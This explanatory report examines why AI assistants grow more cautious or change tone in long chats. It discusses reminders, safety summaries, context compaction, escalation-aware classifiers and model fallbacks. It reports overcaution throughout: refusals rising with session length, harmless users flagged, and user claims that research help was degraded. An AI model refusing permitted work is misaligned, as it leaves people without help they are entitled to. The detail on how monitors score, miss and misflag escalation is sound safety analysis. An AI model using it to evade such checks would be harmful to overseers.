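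Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both explanations unlikely, because Claude receives no data on a user's usage and Anthropic had recently made a deal for more computing capacity. Neither argument is decisive. Claude processes the whole transcript, so it can detect a long session without usage data, and a deal for future capacity does not rule out a current shortage. The morning messages are better evidence against a wellbeing feature, since a feature designed to protect sleep would presumably check the time. Repeated goodnights are also a poor way to save computing power, because each one uses tokens and users can carry on.

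Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models, which suggests that it was an unintended result of training. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating phrases that people use in such situations. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research lab, proposed that the cause could instead be a hidden system prompt or a nearly full context window that leads the model to wrap up.

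The published prompts give the first of those ideas little support. Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) lists the main changes made that April, none of which concerns sleep. Under one new rule, Claude should not ask users to stay once they want to stop, but the rule does not instruct Claude to tell them to leave. The November version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has no instruction about sleep or breaks either. It does include an instruction to care consistently for the user's "mental and physical wellbeing", which could lead a model to give bedtime advice. In that case, a real safeguard would have produced behaviour it did not specify. Unpublished instructions or inserted reminders could also have played a part.

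A few comparisons could have narrowed the list. Anthropic does not apply its app's system prompt to the API, so if Claude gave the same advice in equally long API conversations with no system prompt, the app's instructions could not be the only cause. If the advice became more common at busy hours in otherwise identical conversations, that would have supported the theory about saving computing power. If it appeared only near the length limit, that would have supported the theory about a full context window. A habit learned in training should appear in both the app and the API, at any hour, and should change when Anthropic releases a new model.

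An outdated timestamp could also explain the wrong times. The app's prompt has a placeholder called currentDateTime, and Anthropic has said it supplies the date at the start of each conversation. If the service also fills in the hour and never updates it, a user who starts at 11 pm and returns after breakfast would still appear to be working at night. Anthropic could check this by comparing the advice with each conversation's starting time. The reports included none of these comparisons, so a training habit is the most plausible explanation but is not established.

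A similar dispute arose in November 2026, when some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning research. In *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, Pearl (2026) reports that a spokesperson said Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", but had limited some research skills while training Claude Fable 5.2. Such a limit is deliberate, but it is present from the first turn. It could explain why a model is weak at a task throughout a conversation, but not why it does the task well at turn 5 and badly at turn 60.

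### How much a change in refusals proves

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far a rise in refusals should shift an observer's opinion:

odds of a safeguard after the rise = odds before × P(rise | safeguard) / P(rise | no safeguard)

Suppose an observer starts with a 10% belief (odds of 1 to 9) that an adaptive safeguard is active, and assumes that such a safeguard would always raise refusals. If half of all models refuse more in long sessions anyway, as in the eight-model comparison, seeing a rise only doubles the odds, which brings the belief to 18%. A large rise is rarer, and if a quarter of models showed one without any safeguard, seeing one would bring the belief to 31%. These inputs are guesses based on a handful of models, but they show why a safeguard can remain the less likely explanation even after a large rise.

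Safeguards can be active even when the refusal rate stays steady. If a safeguard adds ten refusals per hundred requests while drift removes ten, the total stays the same. A safeguard can also act without a refusal, for example by shortening replies.

A change in the refusal rate is informative only if the requests stay comparable, because a session that moves to more sensitive subjects will draw more refusals even from an unchanged model. It also helps to check performance on harmless tasks at the same length. If that performance falls as refusals rise, as with GPT-4.1-nano, a general loss of quality becomes a more likely explanation. If it holds steady, a cause specific to risky subjects becomes more likely, though that cause could still be the model's fixed training.

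## Text that the service adds to or removes from a conversation

A service can change an assistant's behaviour partway through a session without changing the model, by adding text the user did not write or dropping text the user assumes is still there. Either change takes effect between turns, so a reply can differ sharply from the one before it.

### The long conversation reminder

In long chats with Claude, Anthropic may add a block of instructions called the long conversation reminder to the end of the user's message. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a Spanish-language page with the prompts in English, explains in a version dated November 2025 that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". Claude should follow the reminder where it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal. In January 2026 Anthropic reworded this explanation and added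 the reminder to its list of named reminders.

The reminder is missing from one later published prompt, the May 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), which lists five others. It appears again in Anthropic's July prompt for Claude Opus 5 and in the September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). By November, Anthropic also listed it for the older Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic may not have used the reminder with Claude Opus 4.8, or may have mentioned it only in a prompt version that it does not publish.

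None of these prompts gives the reminder's wording, the conversation length at which it appears, or how often it repeats. The reminder's name and stated purpose suggest that length triggers it.

The evidence about the wording comes from users. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald quotes four passages that appeared in Claude's thinking log, which displays the model's reasoning. They instruct Claude to skip flattery, point out flaws in dubious ideas, watch for signs of mania or psychosis, and give honest feedback even when it is unwelcome.

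Anthropic's *Prompt di sistema di Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) includes the same passages in the ordinary system prompt and does not mention the reminder. If the reminder did contain them, it gave Claude Opus 4.1 no new rules, because those rules had applied since the first turn. The model could also have been repeating its system prompt as it reasoned, and users could have mistaken this for inserted text. That is less likely because Anthropic later confirmed that it inserts such reminders.

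By November 2025, the published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 no longer contained the passages on flattery and dubious ideas. If the reminder still contained them, it would have added rules that were absent at the start of the chat.

### An abrupt change of tone

Fitzgerald complains that the reminder turns Claude from a collaborator into a critic. According to Fitzgerald, users who saw the instructions felt watched and judged, and one said that every long chat became a discussion of the reminders. These are personal reports, with no count of affected chats and no comparison with long chats that had no reminder. Reading the instructions in the log may also have changed how users interpreted the next reply. Fitzgerald says the reminder treats long engagement as suspicious in itself, but none of the four quoted passages does so.

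An abrupt change is still plausible. Take again the instruction worth 1,000 ordinary tokens, whose share of the model's attention falls to 5% after 19,000 tokens of conversation. If the service repeats the instruction at the end of the latest message, the two copies together have

2,000 / (2,000 + 19,000) ≈ 9.5%

of the attention. In this simplified calculation, the instruction regains the share it had about 9,500 tokens into the chat. It lost that share over many turns, so the user may never have noticed, but it recovers in one. The most recent text may also count for more than its length suggests, as the latest documents did in Laban's summaries.

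The friendliness that users missed may therefore have come partly from drift, and Claude's more critical behavior may have been closer to what Anthropic had specified. But a reminder can also overcorrect. The 2025 prompt asked Claude to be warm and empathetic in casual and advice-driven conversations, and none of the passages Fitzgerald quotes from the reminder repeats this. A reminder that restated only the stricter rules would make Claude more critical late in a chat than it was at the start.

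There is good reason to restate instructions in general, since reminders helped in both Laban's and Dongre's experiments. Developers also use reminders for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, Pydantic's *System reminders* describes a programming tool that can repeat a line such as "Stay focused on the original request" at set intervals.

Whether the long conversation reminder counts as adaptive moderation depends on its contents. A repeated rule to watch for psychosis fits the definition because it is a safeguard that gets stronger as the chat grows, whereas a repeated rule against flattery corrects the assistant's style. Anthropic states that it will never send Claude a reminder that reduces its restrictions, so a genuine reminder should not make Claude less careful.

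Asking Claude why its tone changed may not help. In its prompt for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic told the model not to attribute its behaviour to its system prompt, because users cannot see that prompt and would find the explanation confusing. Under several of the 2026 prompts, if mental health concerns emerge during a conversation, Claude should also raise them kindly and avoid "recounting or auditing" its earlier behaviour. A user could then see the new tone without being told what had changed.

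Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to keep such instructions out of the thinking log, but also asks for clear information about what changes and why. If Anthropic only kept the instructions out of the log, users would lose their main evidence that the reminder had appeared.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

A reminder affects the chat where it appears, while OpenAI's safety summaries carry caution from one chat into another. The summaries address cases where a person shows signs of harmful intent in one conversation, then makes a related request in a second that may look harmless on its own.

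OpenAI described the system in May 2026. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about the earlier conversation. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to take such notes into account, so it can de-escalate, withhold details or suggest something safer.

The system covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Notes are limited to facts relevant to safety, and OpenAI distinguishes them from ChatGPT's personalisation and long-term memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context might matter and how long the model should consider it.

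Suppose that last week the museum volunteer used another chat to write a label about a quarryman who threatened to blow up his foreman's house. Ideally, the system would recognise this as local history and write no note. But if it wrote one and left out that the threat dated from the nineteenth century, the assistant could mistake her question about black powder for the next step in a plan. The reason for its caution would then be in the note, and not in any of the afternoon's 60 turns.

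OpenAI's tests in simulated high-risk conversations measured how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, or specify whether these are relative gains or percentage points. The figures still set an upper limit on the earlier performance. If b is the earlier rate of safe responses and g is the gain, the new rate cannot exceed 100%, so

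relative gain: b × (1 + g) ≤ 1, so b ≤ 1 / (1 + g)

percentage points: b + g ≤ 1, so b ≤ 1 − g

The earlier success rate was at most 67% if the 50% gain is relative, or at most 50% if it is in percentage points. Either way, at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests went wrong before the update. The new rate could be high or low, because a rise from 60% to 90% and a rise from 20% to 30% are both relative gains of 50%. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so the results don't show how often the model fails in everyday use.

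OpenAI also evaluated the notes themselves more than 4,000 times, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could mean that about two-thirds of the notes had a small flaw, if every score was a 4 or a 5, or that about one in six was badly wrong, if every score was a 1 or a 5. OpenAI describes the notes as generally accurate, which fits the first pattern better, but it did not publish the distribution of scores.

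Neither score measures how often the system writes a note about someone who poses no risk, or applies an accurate note to an unrelated request. The closest evidence is OpenAI's check on everyday chats, where users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. This suggests the notes do little harm when the subject is plainly unrelated, such as a recipe. Harmless questions that resemble the risk in the note are a harder test, and OpenAI reported no separate result for them.

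OpenAI also did not specify how long it keeps a safety summary, or mention any way for users to see or correct one. The most important feature for explaining a change in the AI's behavior is that a summary can outlast the chat. Starting a new conversation removes any drift caused by the old one's length, but a relevant summary could still apply.

### When earlier text disappears

When a long chat fills the context window, the service has to end the conversation or make room. Axon (2025), in *Anthropic introduces cheaper, more powerful, more efficient Opus 4.5 model*, reported that the Claude apps would be less likely to cut off long chats abruptly. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans*, if a paying user has turned on code execution, a feature that lets Claude run programs, Claude summarises the earlier messages as the chat approaches the limit and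 then continues. The user may see a message that Claude is "organizing its thoughts". Unlike an abrupt ending, an omission from the summary can go unnoticed.

Truncation is a cruder method that drops the oldest messages without replacing them. *Chat history compression*, a guide to the chat platform Devs.ai, describes how the platform uses both methods. As the conversation nears the limit, the platform summarises messages from the beginning of the chat and shows a marker where they were. If the summary fails, it trims the older messages instead. In many apps, users can still scroll up to the original messages, so they may wrongly assume that the model reads them too.

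Other forms of removal are more selective. With a setting in Anthropic's *Context editing*, a developer can have old tool results, such as web pages or the contents of files, cleared from Claude's input once it reaches a chosen size. In the guide's example, clearing starts at 30,000 tokens and spares the three most recent tool uses. Claude's API can also leave out the model's reasoning from earlier turns, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains. (The Claude Code fault of March 2026 discarded such reasoning repeatedly by mistake.)

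The change can be sudden even though the conversation grows slowly. If a service replaces 180,000 tokens of history with a 5,000-token summary, the model loses 97% of that text in a single turn and has only the summary to draw on for that part of the chat. *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025) describes how an assistant lost track of an agreed coding convention after compaction in a long programming session. Its suggested remedies include restating the convention when work resumes and keeping important instructions in a file instead of only in the chat.

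Lost instructions can make an assistant look less capable or less willing. If the volunteer asked for full paragraphs at turn 2 and the summary omits this, the assistant may return to its default style, which for Claude Opus 5 is concise.

Lost context can also make a request look more dangerous. The volunteer's early messages explained that she was writing about a nineteenth-century quarry for a museum. Without them, her question is only about using black powder to split stone, and Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 calls for extra caution around explosives. This safeguard has not changed. The model responds more cautiously because it no longer has the evidence that her request is harmless, so the change is an artifact of the lost context.

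Her session is probably too short for this explanation. Sixty turns came to roughly 25,000 tokens, which would fill an eighth of the smallest context window on Anthropic's paid plans. Those windows are 200,000, 500,000 or 1 million tokens. Long uploaded documents could fill much of the rest, and other products may have smaller windows or start compacting earlier. Compaction can also start well before the window is full. Anthropic compacts Claude Sonnet 5 conversations at 500,000 tokens, although the model has a window of 1 million.

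### Notices of remaining space

A service can also tell the model how much space it has left. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an unofficial comparison of prompts that users extracted from the Claude app in June 2026, includes a notice of a 190,000-token budget. The figure alone does not show how Claude responds to it.

A notice about the remaining context space removes no text, but it could lead the model to save space by shortening an answer, skipping a check or suggesting a stopping point. The user might interpret any of these as reluctance to help. A nearly full context window was one proposed explanation for the bedtime advice that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

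A model that is saving space should shorten a caption about wildflowers as well as one about explosives, so the subject of the request provides a clue. If the service updates the remaining budget at every turn, replies could gradually get shorter as the budget runs down. After compaction frees space, replies might get longer again, while the assistant forgets earlier details.

### Comparing the changes

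The service's additions and removals leave different traces:

| | Inserted reminder | Safety summary | Truncation or compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Length, a classifier or another condition | A serious safety concern linked to earlier context | The text approaches a size limit |
| **Suddenness** | Can change the next reply | Can affect a new chat from its first turn | Can change the next reply |
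| **Persistence** | One turn or longer, depending on the design | A limited period, across chats | The rest of the chat, unless the missing text returns |
| **Visibility** | Often hidden; some users report seeing it in the thinking log | No user notice described | Sometimes a marker or status message |

How long a reminder lasts depends on whether it stays in the model's input. Anthropic's release notes describe a test feature for developers that limits an inserted message to the current turn, so that repeated reminders do not accumulate. Anthropic has not said whether its own app handles the long conversation reminder this way. If it does, the model could give one unusually critical reply and then a normal one at the next turn. But the critical reply would remain in the conversation history and could still influence later replies.

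A user can look for forgotten facts as well as extra caution. Removing text can cause both. A reminder or a safety summary leaves the earlier messages in place, so it explains caution much better than a forgotten date. Compaction could explain why the volunteer's reply was short and cautious and why the date was forgotten, but her chat was probably far from the limit. That makes separate causes more likely for the forgotten date and the warning about explosives.

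## Classifiers that judge the whole conversation

A classifier could have caused the museum volunteer's warning about explosives by reacting to her latest message alone, as it would have at turn 1, or by reacting to that message together with the 59 turns before it. An escalation-aware classifier's score depends on both the latest message and how the conversation has developed.

### Risk spread over several turns

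A filter with no memory scores each message separately and flags any that reaches a fixed threshold. This works when a harmful request arrives in one piece, but not when the harm lies in a combination of requests. An office assistant can reasonably tell a user which building a colleague works in, or when she finishes for the day, but a user who collects enough such answers knows where to find her alone. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation, where the session as a whole breaks a policy although every turn scores below the threshold.

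Averaging the scores does not help, as Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after four turns and still 0.5 after forty, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Repetition has to add something. Corll's own formula works from a list of suspicious phrases and needs no language model:

score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + bonuses

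The filter adds bonuses when a conversation matches several kinds of phrase, when its scores rise steadily, and when it repeats nearly identical messages. Four turns that each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase now reach a total of 0.95, and the filter blocks the request. If only the last of four turns matches, with a score of 0.3, the total is 0.41 and the request passes.

The formula matches listed phrases and cannot account for the meaning of a conversation. It flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, or 1.2%, typically because role-play, creative writing or a discussion of AI contained a listed phrase. Length alone adds little to the score, since one match in 60 turns raises the share term by less than 0.01.

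### Three signals and one threshold

Mishra and colleagues track three things that can change gradually: the topic, the information the assistant has revealed, and its willingness to comply.

The first signal is the distance from the opening topic:

S₁ = 1 − (e₀ · eₜ) / (‖e₀‖ ‖eₜ‖)

Here e₀ and eₜ are embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of the user's opening purpose and of the conversation at turn t. S₁ is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

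The second signal is the accumulated information about each person, organisation or place k:

S₂ = Σₖ wₖ aₖ² / Σₖ wₖ(max)

The system keeps a list of facts that could identify or expose k. The share that the assistant has already revealed is aₖ, and wₖ is the combined sensitivity of the revealed facts, where each fact has a weight from 0.05 (public) to 0.35 (restricted). If the assistant revealed the whole list, wₖ would reach its maximum, wₖ(max). Squaring aₖ makes the last few facts revealed count most.

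The third signal measures growing compliance. The system marks each reply as 1 if it refuses or hedges and 0 otherwise, and fits a straight line to the last six turns:

S₃ = − slope of the line

S₃ is positive when refusals are becoming rarer. The system then rescales the first and third signals to lie between 0 and 1, and adds all three with default weights:

S₁′ = S₁ / 2

S₃′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−κS₃))

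R = 0.35 S₁′ + 0.45 S₂ + 0.20 S₃′

The constant κ sets how strongly the score reacts to a change in refusals. By default, the system warns when R reaches 0.45. A flat refusal trend gives S₃′ = 0.5, so a session in which nothing has changed still scores 0.10.

In an invented example, a user asks an office assistant for help with a colleague's leaving party. The system tracks six equally sensitive facts about the colleague, so S₂ reduces to a³, and κ is 4.

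| Turn | The user asks for | Facts revealed | S₁′ | S₂ | S₃′ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ideas for the party | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Her job title | 1 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | The part of town she lives in (refused) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 4 | Her office building | 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 5 | Her route home (refused) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
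| 6 | Her working hours | 3 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 7 | The part of town she lives in | 4 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 8 | Her route home | 5 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Suppose that a filter with no memory flags messages at 0.5 and gives none of these more than 0.2. It lets all eight through. The session score crosses 0.45 at turn 8:

0.35 × 0.35 + 0.45 × 0.58 + 0.20 × 0.67 = 0.52

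The formula gives the same score whether the user is a stalker or is planning a surprise and needs to know where to intercept the guest of honour.

It could also flag the museum volunteer. Suppose her captions follow one quarryman and cover his job, quarry, working hours, village and walk to work. With the same distance from the opening topic and no refusals, R would be 0.48. If he were the only person in the session, marking all six facts as public would not lower R, because the formula divides by the highest possible total for the same facts.

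### How well the scores separate risky sessions from harmless ones

To test the design, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 artificial sessions of eight user turns each. Half became risky in one of three ways, and the other half were harmless sessions matched to them by topic. Because all the sessions were the same length, a detector could not identify the risky ones by counting turns.

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning:

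AUROC = P(a random risky session scores higher than a random harmless one)

A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means ranking no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means harmless sessions tend to score higher.

On the 240 sessions held back for testing, the weighted sum scored only 0.598. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of the risky sessions would also have flagged two-thirds of the harmless twins. The sum ranked two of the three kinds of risk almost perfectly, but it scored 0.159 on the third, in which the user gathered facts about a person. The harmless twins in that group concerned famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, whose biographies, like a history exhibition, are full of names and places. The software recognised more of these there than in the sessions about invented targets.

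The researchers also trained a small neural network to read the signals turn by turn, with a penalty that discouraged it from relying on length. Its score fell from 0.993 to 0.829 after a language model reworded the templates behind the sessions, so some of the first result came from memorised wording.

A harder test used 750 human-written conversations that gradually escalated and 222 harmless real chats, each with three user turns. The network had trained only on artificial sessions. The researchers compared it with Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, general safety classifiers that read the whole transcript.

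| Detector | AUROC, artificial sessions | AUROC, human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.063 |
| Trained network | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The two general classifiers ran on a reworded version of the artificial test with five kinds of risk. Qwen3Guard recognised gradual escalation almost every time, so the transcript clearly contains the information needed to detect it. The weighted sum ranked the sessions in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

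A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. At the threshold the researchers had set on artificial sessions, the trained network caught only 21% of the human-written risky sessions and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Another version of the network flagged every ordinary chat in a sample at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The researchers chose 0.492 using ordinary chats from the same source, so it may work less well on chats from other sources. A small recalibration could therefore make an assistant suddenly much more cautious, without any change in the model or in what users write.

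Reading more of the conversation does not always help either. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that uses a model's internal signals to score the user's messages. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.81 when it scored each message separately and kept the highest score, but 0.74 when it scored the whole history at once, probably because harmless messages diluted the signal from the risky ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, scoring the full history worked slightly better than scoring single messages, but neither method did much better than chance.

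### When length does the work

Mishra and colleagues built sessions of equal length because of a flaw in CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations. All 750 of its gradually escalating sessions had three user turns, and all 1,050 sessions in the comparison group had one. Turn count alone therefore separated the groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. The weighted sum scored 0.9999, which shows only that it did about as well as turn count. The comparison group also included many direct harmful requests, so it was not a harmless baseline.

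Length is a confound here because it differs between the groups, so a detector can appear to recognise risk when it is recognising length. To remove this confound, the researchers compared the same escalating sessions with 132 harmless chats that also had three user turns. The weighted sum fell from 0.9999 to 0.083. S₁ measures how much a conversation wanders, and ordinary users wandered more than people with a harmful aim, who tended to stay on their subject. In another sample, a threshold set on CoSafe flagged all 120 harmless multi-turn chats.

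Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, found the same problem in a different task. They tried to predict which of 7,525 simulated misuse attempts would succeed, and reached an AUROC of 0.991. But failed attempts ran for all eight allowed turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the turn count made no difference, because other measurements that grow with length took its place. When they cut all the conversations to six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. A detector trained on this data would have learned to associate shorter conversations with danger, whereas one trained on CoSafe would have learned the opposite.

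A detector can avoid relying on conversation length. The system in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) looks for scams, which had a median length of 14 turns in its test set, compared with 8 for harmless chats. Among conversations of eight turns or fewer, it still caught 96% of the scams and flagged 3% of the harmless chats. It also distinguished the two in every other length band, so its score must depend mostly on content.

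A classifier that has learned to treat length as a sign of risk becomes stricter with every turn of a long, harmless chat, whatever the user writes. This would be adaptive moderation, and the user would naturally look for the message that triggered it, but no particular message did. Under a score like S₁, a user who moves from recipes to tax to travel would fare worse than the volunteer, whose afternoon of captions stays close to one subject.

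A classifier's judgment also depends on how much of the conversation it reads. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) keeps only the latest 24 turns. At turn 60 it would read turns 37 to 60, so any effect of the turn count would stop growing after turn 24. It would also miss the volunteer's explanation at the start that she was writing for a museum, which the assistant could still have in its context.

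Other designs are meant to catch problems before they occur. The framework in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) estimates after each turn whether and when a conversation will become unsafe, and it anticipated 88% of the violations in its tests. If a service acted on such forecasts, its assistant could become cautious even when every message so far was acceptable.

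### Classifiers built for live services

A classifier in a live service must use little enough compute to run on every message, and it must rarely interrupt ordinary users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic approached this for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A question about black powder would probably fall outside that scope, although Anthropic also runs other classifiers.

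An earlier version checked the user's input and the model's output separately, so it could miss a reply that looked harmless on its own but not when read with the request. The newer system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. It can use earlier turns, but unlike Mishra's formula, it doesn't keep a running total that the conversation raises.

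To save computing power, the system works in two stages. The first is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations the model has already computed for its reply. At each token it calculates

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The system smooths the probe's output over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word cannot set it off. If the smoothed score is high enough, a larger classifier, based on the model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines the raw scores:

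final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × larger classifier

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, as a trial alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so fewer than 1% of the exchanges sent to the second stage were flagged. The first published version of these classifiers had refused 0.38% of queries. Some of the queries flagged in the trial were presumably harmful, so the share of harmless queries flagged by mistake was probably below 0.05%.

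A classifier's average flag rate over all traffic is a poor guide to how often it flags people who work close to a sensitive subject. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for cyberattack requests, and their results informed the safeguards that Google has deployed in its Gemini models. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, which the team had designed to resemble an attack. A museum caption about explosives is likewise harmless but close to what a classifier is meant to flag.

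In the same study, a probe's accuracy on long text depended heavily on how it combined its scores. A probe that averaged over all tokens flagged only 0.5% of very long harmless prompts, but it missed 99% of the long harmful ones because the harmless text diluted them. A probe that used the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the harmful prompts, but its false positive rate rose from 1.1% on short ordinary prompts to 82% on long ones, since a longer text has more chances for a stray high score. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Its false positive rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%, and it missed 3% of the long harmful prompts. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, so the effect of length would be far weaker in a 60-turn chat.

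### How false positives add up

A filter with no memory also flags more long sessions than short ones, although it never becomes stricter. If it flags each harmless turn with probability p, independently of the others, then over n turns

P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of a flag on each turn (p) is 0.1%, a 100-turn session has a 9.5% chance of at least one flag, and the volunteer's 60-turn session has a 5.8% chance. If p is 0.05%, her chance falls to 3%.

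Flags in real conversations are not independent. A filter that wrongly flags a mention of black powder once will probably do so again, so flags cluster in a few sessions. At the same average rate, fewer sessions contain a flag than the formula predicts, but each of those sessions has several. A cluster late in a session can look to the user like growing strictness, even if it only reflects the subject of the latest messages.

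Some developers count errors by conversation for this reason. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) describe a system that updates a safety score at each turn and halts the conversation if the score falls too low. They measure the share of harmless conversations halted at any point. GPT-4.1, judging one turn at a time, halted about 13% of real harmless chats but none of the artificial ones. In tests by Sheta and colleagues, a threshold that flagged 9% of artificial harmless chats flagged 91% of real ones, which were longer and messier. To halt at most 5% of harmless 60-turn sessions, a filter with no memory could flag no more than about one harmless turn in 1,170.

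The total number of flagged sessions cannot show whether a filter becomes stricter as a conversation goes on. Suppose one filter flags 0.1% of harmless turns throughout, while another's rate climbs evenly from 0.05% at turn 1 to 0.15% at turn 100. Over 100 harmless turns, each has a 9.5% chance of flagging a session at least once. But across 1,000 such sessions, the first filter would flag about 50 turns in each half of the conversation, while the second would flag about 37 in the first half and 63 in the second.

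Telling the two filters apart therefore requires comparing similar requests made early and late in many sessions. A single flag at turn 60 is consistent with either filter. If the volunteer's question about black powder did trigger a classifier, it might also have done so at turn 1.

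## What follows a flag: model switches, delays and account-wide checks

A classifier's flag is only a score above a threshold. The user notices what the service does next, which may be to send the request to another model, delay the reply while a second check runs, block the request, or check the whole account more closely for a while. Some of these measures continue long after the message that triggered them.

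### Claude's switch to a weaker model

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its newest models. If they flag a request to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, the service can rerun it on a less capable Claude model in the same conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and data from connected apps. A user who asks for a summary of a long file may therefore see a switch because of a page she hasn't read.

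Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives similar rules for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The topic determines which model answers:

| Flagged topic | From Opus 5 | From Opus 5.5 | From the Fable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses, such as virology | No fallback | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
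| Some work on building frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 can answer a toxicology question that would trigger a switch away from the more capable Opus 5.5. A user who upgrades may therefore be interrupted more often while doing the same work. Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, and does not recommend these models for professional biology research. On Opus 5.5, everyday questions about symptoms or lab results should not cause a switch.

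The rules also change over time. Anthropic updated the Fable models' biology classifier on 6 August 2026 in its own apps and developer platform. The versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were due to follow. Until they did, the same question could be treated differently depending on where the user asked it.

After a switch, the app shows a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The model picker then stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Anthropic does not give a reason, but a likely one is that the flagged text is sent to the model again with every new message. Anthropic warns that switching back may trigger another fallback while the original request is still in the conversation.

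One flag at turn 20 can therefore affect turns 21 to 60, even if every later message is harmless. By turn 60, the classifier may be no stricter than it was at turn 1, but the user has had a less capable model for 40 turns and may have forgotten the notice that explained it. This is adaptive moderation, because an earlier turn determines which model answers the later ones. The model picker still shows the change after the notice has scrolled out of sight.

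Users can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose a weaker model. Two people may get different results from the same request. Anthropic says its work to reduce false positives includes considering "account trust signals", but it does not list them.

Anthropic doesn't publish false positive rates for these classifiers, but its billing rules suggest how the rates compare. If a classifier blocks a request before any output, Anthropic charges for the request when the block concerns biology, frontier model development or the extraction of reasoning. It describes these as the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity blocks at the same stage, so the false positive rate is presumably higher for those.

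### The same flag through the API

Developers who use Claude through the API have to set up fallbacks themselves. Without them, a flagged request stops. In the example in Anthropic's developer documentation, the API returns an empty reply with the stop reason "refusal", the category "cyber" and a one-sentence explanation. The response also carries the standard HTTP success code, so a program that checks only for error codes would treat the empty reply as normal.

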